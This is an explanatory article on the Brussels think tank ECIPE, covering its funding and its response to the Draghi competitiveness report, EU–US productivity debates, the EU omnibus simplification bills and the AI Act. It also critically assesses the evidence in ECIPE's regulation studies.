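# ECIPE on EU competitiveness: the Draghi report, deregulation and the AI Act

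## ECIPE, the Draghi report and the EU's simplification laws

The European Centre for International Political Economy (ECIPE) is a small think tank in Brussels that publishes on trade, digital policy and the European economy. Fredrik Erixon and Razeen Sally founded it in 2006, as recorded in *European Centre on the International Political Economy*, its entry in On Think Tanks' directory of policy institutes. According to the entry, ECIPE's outlook comes from "the classical tradition of free trade and an open world economic order", and its stated aim is to weigh the costs and benefits of European economic policy for a general public. The directory lists 16 staff in 2025 and 29 publications in 2024, both well below the Belgian average.

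In recent years ECIPE's economists have examined why the European Union has fallen behind the United States. They argue, partly in reply to Mario Draghi's 2024 report for the European Commission, that Europe invests too little in research and technology and regulates too much. They apply this argument to the "omnibus" bills, which are meant to simplify existing EU law, and to the AI Act.

### The authors and the funding

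Fredrik Erixon is the most senior of the writers relevant here. According to the Martens Centre's *Fredrik Erixon* page, he was chief economist of Timbro, a Swedish free-market think tank, before ECIPE, and has also worked as an analyst at the bank JP Morgan. He signed *Keeping Up with the US* (2024), a policy brief on the productivity gap, as ECIPE's director, though On Think Tanks lists Matthias Bauer as ECIPE's leader that year. His co-authors were Oscar Guinea, a senior economist, and Oscar du Roy, a junior economist. ECIPE's staff list also includes Andrea Dugo and Vanika Sharma, both economists, and Erik van der Marel, the chief economist. Most of their texts are signed blogs and briefs, so the views are their own and not necessarily the institute's.

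Much of ECIPE's money comes from Sweden. Erixon told the journalist David Cronin, for *Are European Think Tanks Corporate Lobbyists By Another Name?* (2011), that ECIPE's budget the previous year was about €1 million and that its base funding came from the Free Enterprise Foundation in Sweden. The Confederation of Swedish Enterprise, an employers' body, and an older business fund set up the foundation in 2003. The foundation says its purpose was to give long-term security to work on public opinion, most of which Timbro, Erixon's former employer, had done. Cronin also listed companies that had contributed to ECIPE's work, including Pfizer, Nokia, Siemens, Google and BP.

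More recently, Blum (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Think tanks in Brussels*, written for the French government's planning office. He examined the finances of 21 institutes and found that ECIPE runs mainly on public and private Swedish funds. He could identify two funders for ECIPE, while Bruegel, the best-known economic think tank in the city, has 60. Blum thinks that relying on a single source makes it more likely that a donor can use this dependence to exert influence, though he says he is not questioning the independence of individual researchers. He used activity reports and the EU Transparency Register, the public list of organisations that deal with the EU institutions, so his count would miss any donor that an institute did not declare.

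In 2011 Erixon told Cronin that he found it "insulting" for a think tank to register as an interest representative in the EU Transparency Register. ECIPE registered in October 2019, according to the copy of its entry in LobbyFacts' *European Centre for International Political Economy (ECIPE)*, but the entry gives no financial figures. Since the register's format changed in September 2021, think tanks no longer have to state what they spend on lobbying.

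ECIPE's *Economic Costs of Ex ante Regulations*, a 2020 study of planned EU laws on online platforms, thanks Google EU for its support. The Dutch campaign group SOMO, in *Innovation or irrelevance*, treats the study as part of Google's lobbying. The study estimated that the new rules would reduce GDP by €85 billion and employment by two million jobs, figures that SOMO says a former chief competition economist of the Commission soon disputed. Although the study is not one of ECIPE's papers on productivity or the AI Act, it is a clear case of a company paying for ECIPE research on laws that would bind the company. ECIPE disclosed the support in the study's acknowledgements, which are the best place to look for a sponsor of any single paper.

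### Productivity, TFP and intangible capital

Labour productivity is the value of output produced per hour worked. If a bakery's staff work ten hours in total and add €400 of value to the flour and energy they use, its labour productivity is €40 an hour. Income per person also depends on how many people have jobs and how long they work, so a country can be as productive as its neighbour but have a lower income per person because its people take longer holidays.

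Output per hour can rise for several reasons, and economists separate them with a method called growth accounting:

growth in output per hour = (capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour) + (labour's share of income × growth in skills) + growth in total factor productivity

Total factor productivity (TFP) is the last term, the part of productivity growth that more capital and better-skilled labour do not explain. Suppose output per hour grows by 2% in a year. Capital per hour grows by 3% and earns a third of national income, so it accounts for one percentage point. Skills improve by 0.6% and labour earns the other two thirds, so better skills account for 0.4 points. The remaining 0.6 points are TFP. At the bakery, TFP rises when the same staff with the same ovens sell more bread because someone worked out a better baking schedule.

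Economists usually interpret TFP as technology and efficiency. They can't observe it directly, so they calculate it as the remainder after a subtraction, which means it also includes errors in measuring everything else.

Intangible capital consists of assets without physical form, such as software, data, designs and ways of organising a firm. A supermarket chain that has paid for a stock-control program can run it in a thousand shops for little more than it costs to run in ten, whereas every new shop needs its own shelves and freezers. Economists therefore expect intangibles to favour large firms and large markets. Intangibles also complicate the sum above, because when statisticians don't count a firm's spending on data or reorganisation as investment, its effect appears in TFP instead.

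### The Draghi report

Draghi was president of the European Central Bank from 2011 to 2019 and prime minister of Italy in 2021 and 2022. In September 2023, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen asked him for a report on how Europe could stay competitive. He delivered *The future of European competitiveness* on 9 September 2024. The first part is a strategy. The second is much longer and covers sectors such as energy, chips, cars and medicines, as well as general problems such as skills and finance.

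Meyers (2025) writes in *Can the EU reconcile digital sovereignty and economic competitiveness?* that Draghi sees competitiveness as fundamentally a problem of low economic growth, and better use of technology in every sector as the remedy. Draghi attributes about 70% of the gap in GDP per head between the EU and the United States to lower EU productivity, and most of the productivity gap to digital technology. He argues that Europe largely missed the first internet revolution, both in creating new technology companies and in spreading their tools through the rest of the economy. Only four of the world's 50 largest technology companies are European.

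Draghi attributes the gap's persistence to what European firms research. Over two decades, the biggest corporate spenders on research in the United States changed from car and drug makers to software and hardware companies and then to digital platforms, while in Europe car makers stayed at the top. European companies thus kept improving mature products, where large breakthroughs are rare. Young firms with newer ideas struggled to grow across 27 national markets and often turned to American investors. Innovation is the first of the report's main themes. The others are cutting carbon emissions without losing industry to high energy prices, and reducing Europe's dependence on other countries for defence and raw materials.

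Draghi estimated that all this would require an extra €750–800 billion of investment a year, or 4.4–4.7% of the EU's GDP in 2023. For comparison, he noted that Marshall Plan aid after the Second World War came to 1–2% of GDP a year. The figure covers both private and public investment. Draghi expected companies and households to supply most of it, with encouragement from governments and some joint EU borrowing for shared projects.

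Regulation is the part of the report that ECIPE's economists took up most eagerly. More than half of Europe's small and medium-sized firms name regulatory obstacles and paperwork as their greatest challenge, in figures from the report that the legal publication Lawfare relays. Draghi counted about 100 EU laws aimed at technology and over 270 regulators active in digital networks. He described several ways in which these hold firms back:

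- Patent procedures are costly and differ between countries, which discourages young companies from using the whole single market.
- Many technology laws take a precautionary approach and prescribe business practices in advance to prevent possible harm. Draghi's example was the AI Act's extra duties for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power.
- National authorities add requirements of their own to EU rules, so a digital company that expands abroad meets a new set each time.
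- Limits on storing and processing data raise costs and make it harder to assemble large datasets for training AI.

Draghi wanted the Commission to measure the cost of new laws by a single method, appoint a vice-president for simplification, and cut reporting duties by 25%, and by up to 50% for small and medium-sized firms. In *The Future of European Digital Competitiveness*, Guinea and Sharma nonetheless criticise him for failing to connect overregulation with the weakness of Europe's digital sector.

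### Omnibus bills and the simplification targets

An omnibus is a single EU bill that amends several existing laws at once. The EU ordinarily amends each law separately, which can take years and leaves laws that refer to one another inconsistent in the meantime. For an omnibus, the Commission picks a field, identifies the duties it wants to change across the relevant laws, and proposes the amendments together. As with other bills, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each amend the proposal, negotiate a common text and vote. Changes to a regulation apply directly across the EU, while changes to a directive require each member state to rewrite its national law. The Commission usually groups related proposals into a "package".

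The Commission aims to reduce administrative burdens by at least 25% for all companies and at least 35% for small and medium-sized ones before its term ends in 2029. These burdens include the cost of reporting, filing and keeping records, but not the cost of doing what a law demands, such as fitting a filter to a chimney. The Commission estimates that recurring administrative costs total about €150 billion a year, so a 25% cut would save €37.5 billion a year.

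The first package came in February 2025 and covered company sustainability reports and the duty of large firms to check their suppliers for abuses. Among other changes, the Commission proposed raising the threshold for reporting from 250 employees to 1,000. Later packages covered investment programmes, farm policy, mid-sized companies, defence, chemicals, digital rules, the environment, cars, and food safety. There were ten packages by the end of December 2025, and the Commission planned more in its work programme for 2026.

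Critics and supporters disagree about whether to call this simplification or deregulation. Simplification makes rules cheaper to follow while keeping the protection they give, whereas deregulation removes or weakens that protection. Letting a firm send one set of data to one office instead of three is simplification, but no longer requiring the firm to collect the data is deregulation, at least where someone relied on the data. Both count equally towards the 25% target. Blum found that a few of the think tanks that had commented on the first package were firmly against it, another minority were in favour, and the rest were somewhere in between.

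### The AI Act as adopted in 2024

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It regulates AI mainly by use, with duties that grow with the risk.

The top tier covers practices that the Act bans outright. They include social scoring, which means rating people on their general behaviour in a way that leads to unfair treatment, and systems that read employees' or pupils' emotions, unless they are used for medical or safety reasons.

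High-risk systems rank below the banned ones and carry most of the Act's obligations. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that EU law already subjects to outside checks, such as a lift or a medical device. It can also be high-risk if it serves a purpose listed in the Act, in fields such as hiring, exam marking, credit scoring, policing and border control. A listed system can avoid the high-risk classification if it does only a narrow preparatory task and does not profile people.

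The company that develops a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, document how it works, keep logs and make human oversight possible. It must also show that the system conforms to the Act before selling it. The easiest way is to follow technical standards from the European standards bodies, because authorities then presume that the system complies. The standards are important to the timetable because, without them, a developer has to work out alone what a phrase like "appropriate level of accuracy" requires.

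A third tier carries only transparency obligations. Chatbot users must be able to tell that they are dealing with a machine, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must label it. All other systems, from spam filters to most video games, face no new obligations under the risk tiers.

General-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, did not fit this scheme, because a model that can do many tasks has no single use to classify. Lawmakers added a separate chapter for them during the negotiations. Developers must write technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 calculations, must also test for serious dangers and reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission's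 AI Office supervises this chapter, while national authorities enforce most of the rest of the Act.

The duties were to apply in stages:

| Date | What was to start |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on prohibited practices; a duty on firms to train staff who use AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Chapter on general-purpose models; national authorities and most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | High-risk systems on the Act's list of uses; openness duties; the Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models |
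| 2 August 2027 | High-risk systems inside regulated products; general-purpose models already on sale before August 2025 |

The highest fines, for banned practices, reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act's first two stages began on schedule. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025, and the EU's lawmakers adopted it in June 2026, changing the Act before its heaviest duties had taken effect.

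## Europe's productivity gap, and where ECIPE agrees and disagrees with Draghi

ECIPE published its account of Europe's decline in May 2024, four months before Draghi delivered his report. In that policy brief, *Keeping Up with the US*, Erixon and colleagues begin with output per hour worked. It was about $53 in both Europe and the United States in 1990, but by 2022 the United States was 20% ahead. The lead was nearly $15, which implies roughly $75 an hour in Europe and $90 in the United States. These amounts are in 2022 dollars and adjusted for differences in price levels between countries.

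Europe grew by about 1.1% a year over those 32 years, while the United States grew by about 1.7%. To show how such differences add up, the paper compares an economy that grows by 3% a year and doubles in 24 years with one that grows by 1% and doubles in 48. The second figure should be about 70 years (ln 2 ÷ ln 1.01 = 69.7). A 2023 brief by the same authors contains the same mistake and also gives 36 years for growth of 2%. These figures add 12 years for each percentage point of growth lost, as though the relation were linear. The mistake weakens the paper's own argument, because slow growth delays doubling by more than the paper states.

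The brief's text refers to the EU, but its finding that productivity was level with America's in 1990 applies to 19 euro countries. *The EU's Productivity Performance* (Erixon, Guinea and du Roy, 2024) found that output per hour in the whole EU was already 16.3% below the American level in 1995, and 22.8% below it in 2022. The gap widens in both sets of data, but in the EU-wide data most of it already existed in 1995. According to the paper, the decline occurred in western and southern Europe. Central and Eastern European countries are less productive than the EU average but have grown faster, and Sweden has kept up with the United States.

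In 1965, total factor productivity (TFP) was growing by 3% a year in the United States and 4% in 12 euro countries. Growth has since fallen to about 0.5% in each. Europe's rate fell further after the 2008 financial crisis, though the decline had begun well before.

### Four possible causes

Erixon and colleagues attribute the gap to research, intangible capital, the entry and exit of firms, and foreign investment. Their evidence is strongest on research. In 1991 the United States spent almost 40% more on research and development than the EU, and in 2021 it spent 77% more. Both economies have a little over nine researchers per 1,000 people in the labour force. But American inventors file more patents, above all in complex fields such as semiconductors and computer technology, where the American lead in applications grew from 30% in 2000 to 86% in 2021.

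The brief puts investment in intangible capital at 23% of value added in the United States and 17% in nine euro countries. It cites research in which about a fifth of the growth in intangible capital feeds through to TFP. Spending on computers and networks diverged even more. In the late 1990s it made up 4–5% of non-residential investment in both economies. By 2015–2020 the share had risen by almost 16 percentage points in the United States and by 3 in Europe. The brief also says that digital services added 11 percentage points to American growth in 2019, which cannot be right because the whole economy grew by less than 3% that year. The figure is probably a share of growth.

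Erixon and colleagues argue that firm closures free staff and capital for more productive companies, and they cite an estimate that this process accounts for half of total factor productivity growth. From 2008 to 2020, firms opened and closed at a higher rate in the United States than in 12 euro countries, mainly because more of them closed. However, as the authors warn, the American data count establishments and the European data count firms, so a chain that shuts one shop counts as a closure only in the American figures. They also find that start-ups are a larger share of companies in many European countries than in the United States, which doesn't fit the argument well.

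Foreign investors can bring technology and expertise. The EU attracted more foreign investment than the United States in 2013–2015 but has attracted less since 2016. This may hurt future productivity, but it can't explain a gap that opened in the 1990s. The authors acknowledge that the EU does better than the United States in trade.

The brief does not estimate how much of the $15 each cause accounts for, and some of the causes may also be effects. An economy with few software companies, for example, will record little research and little investment in software. Guinea and Sharma similarly attribute the difference in research spending to Europe having few successful digital businesses.

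### France and Arkansas

ECIPE's best-known comparison, *If the EU was a State in the United States* (Erixon, Guinea and du Roy, 2023), ranked EU countries and American states together by GDP per person. In 2000 France was as rich as the 36th state and Germany as the 31st. By 2021 France had fallen below Arkansas, the 48th, and Germany was level with Oklahoma, the 38th. Fourteen member states, which together account for 89% of the EU's GDP, lost places. Ireland and Luxembourg topped the list, but the authors explain that multinationals' profits inflate Irish GDP and that commuters from abroad inflate Luxembourg's.

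One objection is that Europeans have chosen longer holidays over higher incomes. The authors reply that Americans already worked longer hours in 2000 and that the difference has not grown since, so it can't explain why incomes diverged.

The brief's ranking is more reliable than its headline number, which puts American GDP per person 47% above the EU's in 2010 and 82% above it in 2021. These figures are in current dollars, so the gap widens when the dollar strengthens. Krugman, in *Europe v America*, calls this "a really bad measure to use". Berg (2023), in *Why Europe should not worry about US out-performance*, a paper for the Centre for European Reform, shows that prices in the two economies were similar in 2010 but 47% higher in America by 2022, mostly because the dollar had strengthened.

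The authors also forecast that by 2035 the gap in GDP per head between Americans and Europeans will be as big as the one between Europeans and Indians today. They project $96,000 for the United States and $60,000 for the EU, which would put Americans 60% ahead, down from 82% in 2021. The comparison with India holds only for the gap in dollars, because the average European is many times richer than the average Indian.

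### Growth since 2019

More recent figures support ECIPE better. In the spring 2025 blog post *Six Months into the Second von der Leyen Commission*, Erixon reports that output per hour rose by 0.9% in the euro area and 6.7% in the United States between the end of 2019 and mid-2024. American gains were five times as large as the euro area's in industry and three times as large in market services. The euro area did better only in public services.

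The two totals match those of Dias da Silva, Di Casola and colleagues (2024) in *Labour productivity growth in the euro area and the United States*, a study for the European Central Bank. They attribute part of the difference to the business cycle, because European productivity falls more in bad times and recovers more in good ones. They think structural causes probably matter too.

EU productivity growth recovered somewhat in 2025. According to the OECD's *Productivity growth in a challenging global environment* (2026), output per hour grew by only 0.2% in the EU in 2024, against 2.2% in the United States, but preliminary figures for 2025 are 1.4% and 1.7%. EU output per hour was about three quarters of the American level in 2024. The start of 2026 was less encouraging, with the Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* (2026) putting euro-area growth at 0.6% over the year, adjusted for Ireland's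 erratic accounts. In the same publication, Fleming (2026) gives 2.9% for the United States, but his figure excludes farming and so isn't strictly comparable.

### Is Europe really falling behind?

Several economists dispute that the gap has grown, or that it matters as much as ECIPE and Draghi think. Berg found that output per hour grew faster in the EU than in the United States from 2010 to 2022, except during the pandemic, when American employers laid off many of their less productive workers, which raised the average. He attributes America's faster overall growth to a growing population, cheap shale energy and large budget deficits. In OECD data for the 2010s, productivity grew by 1.2% a year in the EU and by less than 1.1% in the United States, so Erixon and colleagues are wrong to write that Europe has "consistently" lagged. But Berg wrote before the weak European figures for 2024,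 and 2010 is a favourable starting year for his argument.

BNP Paribas' *European productivity* (2026) describes a gap with the United States that widened mainly in two jumps, after the 2009 recession and again after Covid-19. Over 20 years the EU kept pace with Japan and did better than the United Kingdom, so the bank's economists see the United States as the exception, but the EU's gap with it remains.

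Krugman, a Nobel laureate in economics, has a more fundamental objection. He accepts the growth figures but disputes what others infer from them about living standards. In *Europe v America* he imagines two countries with 100 workers each. Half the American workers make technology, and everyone else in both countries makes ordinary goods with equal productivity. Then productivity in technology doubles, and competition halves the price of technology. American output rises by 50% at the old prices, but at the new prices it is worth the same as before. Europeans buy the cheaper technology too, so their living standards haven't fallen behind.

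Actual data show a similar pattern. Krugman's May 2026 post, *Challenging the Narrative of European Decline*, compares output per hour at each year's own prices, adjusted for differences in price levels between countries. By this measure, euro area productivity was 86% of the American level in 2000 and 87% in 2024. The table restates the main estimates as Europe's shortfall from the American level.

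| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Output per hour, constant prices, 19 euro countries | level (1990) | 17% behind (2022) |
| Output per hour, constant prices, whole EU | 16% behind (1995) | 23% behind (2022) |
| Output per hour, each year's prices, euro area | 14% behind (2000) | 13% behind (2024) |
| GDP per person, current dollars, whole EU | 32% behind (2010) | 45% behind (2021) |

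ECIPE's own work partly supports Krugman's explanation. Guinea and Sharma note that from 2000 to 2019 productivity grew faster in the EU than in the United States in many sectors, including retail and public administration, and that the clear American advantage was in digital technology. But van Ark (2026), in *Rewiring Europe's Productivity Framework*, told a European Central Bank conference that the gap comes mostly from differences within sectors rather than from Europe having the "wrong" ones. That leaves less of the gap for Krugman's mechanism to explain, although faster growth inside the technology sector also counts as within-sector growth.

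The best reply to Krugman comes from Aghion, Bergeaud and Garicano in *The Mismeasurement of Europe's Productivity*. They point out that his comparison values output at each year's prices. If a country makes twice as many computers and their price halves, his measure records no growth, so it can't show how much either economy's output has grown. Adjusted for each country's own inflation, output per hour has grown by about 0.85% a year in France and 1.93% in the United States over three decades.

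In *Europe Versus America*, Krugman answered that he had never denied this. He thinks constant prices are misleading for comparing past living standards. They imply, for example, that Dutch workers were 25% more productive than Americans in 2000, which few people believed at the time. Aghion and colleagues accept that figure.

Luis and Pieter Garicano, in Silicon Continent's *European stagnation is real*, instead question whether Europeans share equally in the gains from American technology. High pay in software draws workers away from other jobs, which also raises American wages in services that can't be imported, such as haircuts. Technology companies also keep much of the gain as profit, which goes largely to American shareholders. In 2021, the median American household's income was 31% higher than the median German household's and 52% higher than the median French household's. These figures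 cover a single year, so they can't show that the lead has grown. Krugman adds that GDP consists of wages and profits, so if America's had grown faster than Europe's, the comparison at each year's prices would show it.

The exchange supports ECIPE's 2024 brief more than its 2023 one. Krugman and his critics agree that European output per hour has grown more slowly, which is the 2024 brief's main claim. They still disagree about whether Europeans have become poorer relative to Americans, as the comparison with Arkansas suggests. Even the finding that Europe and the US started level in 1990 depends on valuing 1990 output at 2022 prices.

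### Research spending, and the comparison with China

ECIPE largely agrees with Draghi's diagnosis. Dugo (2025), in *The Draghi Report Turns One Today*, agrees that Europe failed to benefit from the digital revolution and says that ECIPE published the argument first. He lists a 2022 paper on competitiveness, the comparison with American states, the May 2024 brief, and a July 2024 paper in which ECIPE blamed low private research spending, weak finance for innovative firms and excessive regulation. He also concedes that most experts had known this for a decade, and credits Draghi with documenting it more systematically and authoritatively.

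ECIPE's economists, including Dugo, want the EU to spend 4% or 5% of GDP on research, above its official target of 3%. The EU set that target in 2000 and still hasn't met it 25 years later. *The EU's Productivity Performance* puts research spending at €355 billion, or 2.23% of GDP, so reaching 4% or 5% would have required roughly €280–440 billion more a year. The economists argue that the 3% target reflected the economy of the 1990s and that knowledge has become more important since, but they don't show why the right figure is 4% or 5%. Most of the increase would have to come from companies, which already do 58% of the research, and the economists suggest tax incentives to encourage it.

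Dugo also notes that China spends 2.6% of GDP on research, more than the EU. BNP Paribas' economists consider productivity comparisons with China misleading, because a country with half the EU's GDP per person can grow quickly by catching up. China's larger research share reflects its priorities, but doesn't measure how productive its economy is.

ECIPE's comparison of 5G subscribers is weaker because it uses absolute numbers. Guinea and Sharma count 223 million subscribers to 5G mobile networks in the EU, 317 million in the United States and 851 million in China, but China has about three times as many people as the EU. Per 100 inhabitants, the figures are roughly 50 for the EU, 60 for China and over 90 for the United States, so most of China's apparent lead over the EU comes from its larger population.

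### Subsidies and State aid

ECIPE disagrees with Draghi most sharply over industrial policy. State aid is government support for selected companies, and EU law restricts it so that rich countries can't outbid poor ones. Since 2020 it has amounted to 1–2.5% of the EU's GDP each year. Draghi wants to enforce the restrictions again and fund more industrial projects jointly at EU level.

Dugo shares Draghi's dislike of national subsidies. He criticises the Commission for further loosening the rules on them in its Clean Industrial Deal of February 2025. By ECIPE's estimate, member states had already given industry over €600 billion in green subsidies between 2014 and 2022. But he doubts that European subsidies would work much better, except that they would distort the single market less. Erixon and colleagues cite an IMF estimate that a European copy of the Inflation Reduction Act, the American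 law that subsidises clean technology, would reduce the EU's GDP by 0.6%.

America's record complicates this position, because the country ECIPE holds up as a model subsidised heavily while it pulled ahead. BNP Paribas' economists argue that the strength of American companies cannot be separated from federal support. By their figures, the American private sector received public spending and debt forgiveness worth 25.5% of GDP in 2020–21, while Europe committed barely 4%. From 2020 to 2024, American companies' research spending grew four times as fast as EU companies'. The timing doesn't prove that federal support caused this growth, since much of the support went to keeping businesses alive during the pandemic.

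ECIPE's economists favour tax incentives and want the EU to double its research budget, but they object to officials choosing which firms and activities should succeed.

### How much of the report the EU has carried out

In September 2025, Dugo mainly criticized the slow progress on Draghi's recommendations. Draghi had made 176 and intended 105 of them to be carried out within one to three years. A year after his report, nearly all of the Commission's initiatives were still only proposals. Dugo blamed a lack of political will and cited the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, which found that 53% of the measures need no new public investment.

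Progress looks slightly better in figures from the European Policy Innovation Council, a think tank that divides the Draghi report into 383 recommendations. Colliander's *Två år efter Draghirapporten* (2026) cites the council's finding that the EU had fully carried out 11.2% of them when Dugo wrote and 15.7% by July 2026. Including partly completed measures, the share was 41.3% in July 2026 and about 31% in September 2025, the latter inferred from the increases reported in Xinhua's *Europe's drive for competitiveness gets tougher two years after Draghi report* (2026). Institut Montaigne's *Implementing the Draghi Report* (2026), which tracks more than 560 recommendations, puts implementation at 30%. Dugo was right that little was finished, but he judged the measures after one year, and Draghi had allowed up to three years for them.

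Progress also varies greatly by field. *The Draghi report, two years on* (Díez Catalán, 2026), a blog post for Spain's central bank, finds that the EU has carried out nearly 40% of the measures on critical raw materials but barely 1% of those on energy. In defence, the share at least partly completed rose from 22% to 53% in ten months, as governments came to doubt American protection. Díez Catalán concludes that the EU acts where its members feel a shared urgency, and that the main obstacle elsewhere is getting 27 countries to agree.

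ECIPE's economists have since put more weight on technology and its regulation. In March 2026, Erixon and Guinea argued in *Europe's competitiveness problem is a technology problem* that Europe is holding back its new economic resources by regulating firms and markets harder and faster than anyone else.

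## ECIPE's evidence that regulation slows growth, and its verdict on the omnibus laws

ECIPE published two policy briefs in 2025 on how regulation holds back the use of technology in Europe. In the first, from January, Guinea and Sharma criticise Draghi for not connecting overregulation with Europe's weak digital sector. This is a little unfair, because he did list ways EU rules hold back technology companies. Guinea and Sharma are more interested in the companies that use technology, and argue that productivity rises when ordinary firms adopt digital tools, but that EU law makes these tools more expensive or less useful.

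### Counting pages

To measure the growth of regulation, Guinea and Sharma counted the pages, articles and uses of the word "shall" in EU laws on data, privacy, e-commerce and consumer protection. Between 2016 and 2024, these laws added 833 pages, 758 articles and 3,673 uses of "shall". They treat pages and articles as signs of complexity, and "shall" as a sign of restrictiveness because EU laws use it to impose obligations. *Rules Without End*, an ECIPE blog post by Guinea and du Roy, attributes 562 of the pages to twelve data and privacy laws and the other 271 to seven laws on e-commerce and consumers.

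Guinea and du Roy acknowledge that "shall" can also stop governments from restricting markets. For example, the 2018 regulation on the free flow of non-personal data, which is on their list, forbids member states from making companies store such data on their territory unless public security requires it. The Open Data Directive requires public bodies to release data that companies can reuse. Other laws on the list mainly bind the EU's own institutions, statistical offices or public administrations. In all, about five of the 12 data laws place most of their duties on public bodies.

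The count also leaves out the laws that the new ones replaced. For example, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, replaced a 1995 directive and the national laws implementing it. Three of the 19 texts were still proposals. A fourth, listed as the "ePrivacy Directive (2017)", seems to have been one too, since that directive dates from 2002 and the 2017 text was a proposed replacement that the Commission later dropped.

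The Martens Centre (2026) reports that the average EU act grew from about 4,500 words under the Prodi Commission, which left office in 2004, to about 8,600 under the first von der Leyen Commission, although the number of proposals did not rise substantially. But length is a poor guide to cost, because a one-sentence product ban can cost a company more than fifty pages of definitions would.

Guinea and du Roy also cite a Bank of Spain study that associated each additional provision with a 0.7% fall in the employment rate of the affected sector. This can't be true of provisions in general, because a hundred of them would then halve employment. They also report that from 1998 to 2013 the EU's score on the OECD's index of product market regulation fell by 40%, while the American score fell by only 2%. This complicates their argument, because although Europe had more rules to remove, it was freeing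 its markets much faster than the United States while American productivity was pulling ahead.

### Studies of the GDPR

The best evidence in the January brief comes from other economists' research on the GDPR. Two years after the law took effect, EU firms stored 26% less data than American firms and had cut their computing by 15% relative to American firms. Another study found that the number of new apps fell by half. Comparing firms under the GDPR with firms outside it comes closer to isolating the law's effect than counting pages does. However, the GDPR was partly meant to make companies keep less personal data, and Guinea and Sharma don't give a figure for lost productivity from either study.

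Guinea and Sharma acknowledge that the EU's newer digital laws are too recent for such evidence. These include the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which restricts how the largest platforms may behave, and the Digital Services Act (DSA), which governs how platforms deal with illegal content and other risks. The authors predict the effects of both laws, and of the AI Act, by analogy with the GDPR. Their figures on compliance costs come largely from interested parties. The European Tech Alliance, a group of technology companies, thinks regulation may take up 30% of its members' resources. The second ECIPE brief cites an Amazon survey in which European businesses reported spending 40% of their IT budgets on compliance.

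### The Technology Readiness Index

Guinea, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers, Boosting Growth*, tried to estimate the economic cost of restrictions. They first needed a measure of how widely firms use technology, and built the Technology Readiness Index (TRI) from Eurostat's business surveys. It covers six common technologies:

- online advertising
- cloud computing
- software for managing customer relations
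- software for running core operations such as finance and purchasing
- electronic invoicing
- automatic links with suppliers' or customers' systems

The TRI is the average share of firms that use each of these. If 60% of a country's retailers use cloud computing and 50%, 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% use the other five, its retail sector scores 35%.

From 2014 to 2021, Finland had the highest average score, 50.9%, and Romania the lowest, 15.5%. Germany ranked above France, Italy and Spain, which were all around 30%. Scores varied almost as much by firm size as by country. Across the EU, companies with more than 250 employees scored 57.6% and those with 10 to 49 scored 27.9%. Between 2014 and 2021, the gap between the leading countries and the bottom 40% grew from 23.0 to 26.9 percentage points, though only three of the six technologies have data for both years.

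The index seems to be a reasonable measure of adoption, because it agrees closely with Eurostat's index of digital intensity. It is harder to tell whether regulation explains the differences in adoption. Guinea and colleagues compare the TRI with two OECD scores that run from 0 (open) to 1 (closed). The Services Trade Restrictiveness Index (STRI) covers barriers to trade in services, such as limits on foreign investment and on the movement of professionals. Its digital counterpart, the DSTRI, covers areas such as data flows, electronic payments and online contracts. In the 22 EU countries with data, adoption tends to be lower where restrictions are higher. Finland and Denmark have the two highest TRI scores and fairly open digital trade, while Poland, Greece and Latvia have low TRI scores and more restrictions.

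With so few countries, many other things could produce this pattern. Denmark is also richer than Latvia and has larger companies. The authors say the TRI is also negatively correlated with the OECD's index of product market regulation, but some countries don't fit. Belgium has the fifth-highest barriers in the EU but the sixth-highest TRI score, and it improved more than any other country. Bulgaria has lower barriers than the Netherlands but is near the bottom of the TRI.

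Comparing member states also can't tell us much about the effects of EU law, because they all share it. Finland and Romania both apply the GDPR, so the GDPR alone can't explain why one scores more than three times as high as the other.

### The regression behind the 1.3% figure

The brief's headline result is that a 10% increase in "the combined effect of services trade restrictions and digital technology uptake" goes with 1.3% less value added. It comes from a regression on sectors in each country from 2014 to 2021. In simplified form, the equation is:

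log of value added = 0.005 × TRI − 0.023 × (STRI × TRI) + controls

The controls remove the effects of anything that, in a given year, affects a whole country, such as a recession, or a whole sector across Europe. They also remove permanent differences, such as the large size of Germany's car industry. The interaction term, STRI × TRI, allows the benefit of technology to depend on how restricted trade is. If a sector's TRI rises by ten points, value added rises by about 2.7% when the STRI is 0.1, but by only 0.4% when it is 0.2. One plausible reason is that an online booking system is worth less to a firm that can't easily sell abroad.

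The average value of the interaction term is 5.7. A 10% increase is therefore 0.57, and 0.57 × 0.023 is 0.013, or 1.3%.

The number is easy to misread because the term rises when firms adopt more technology as well as when governments add restrictions. If the TRI goes from 30 to 33 and restrictions stay the same, the first part of the equation adds 1.5% to value added and the second subtracts about 1.3%, leaving a small gain. Value added falls by the full 1.3% only if restrictions rise by 10% and adoption doesn't change. Even then, the 1.3% is not the whole effect of restrictions, because the published results have no separate estimate for the STRI.

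Guinea and colleagues also write that restrictive regulation "depresses digital adoption". None of their regressions tests this, because they all include adoption as a cause, not as the outcome. The claim depends on the comparisons between countries and a similar comparison between four sectors.

The table gives the estimated effect of a 10% rise in the interaction term. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this far from zero if there were no relationship.

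| Outcome | TRI combined with STRI | TRI combined with DSTRI |
|---|---|---|
| Value added | −1.3% (p = 0.08) | −0.1% (p = 0.73) |
| Labour productivity | −0.7% (p = 0.18) | 0.0% (p = 0.94) |

Economists usually look for a p-value below 0.05. The result for value added is above that threshold, though a similar one for turnover is below it (p = 0.02). The result for labour productivity is not significant even at the 10% level, so it is weak evidence for the authors' conclusion that "red tape is weighing down Europe's productivity engine".

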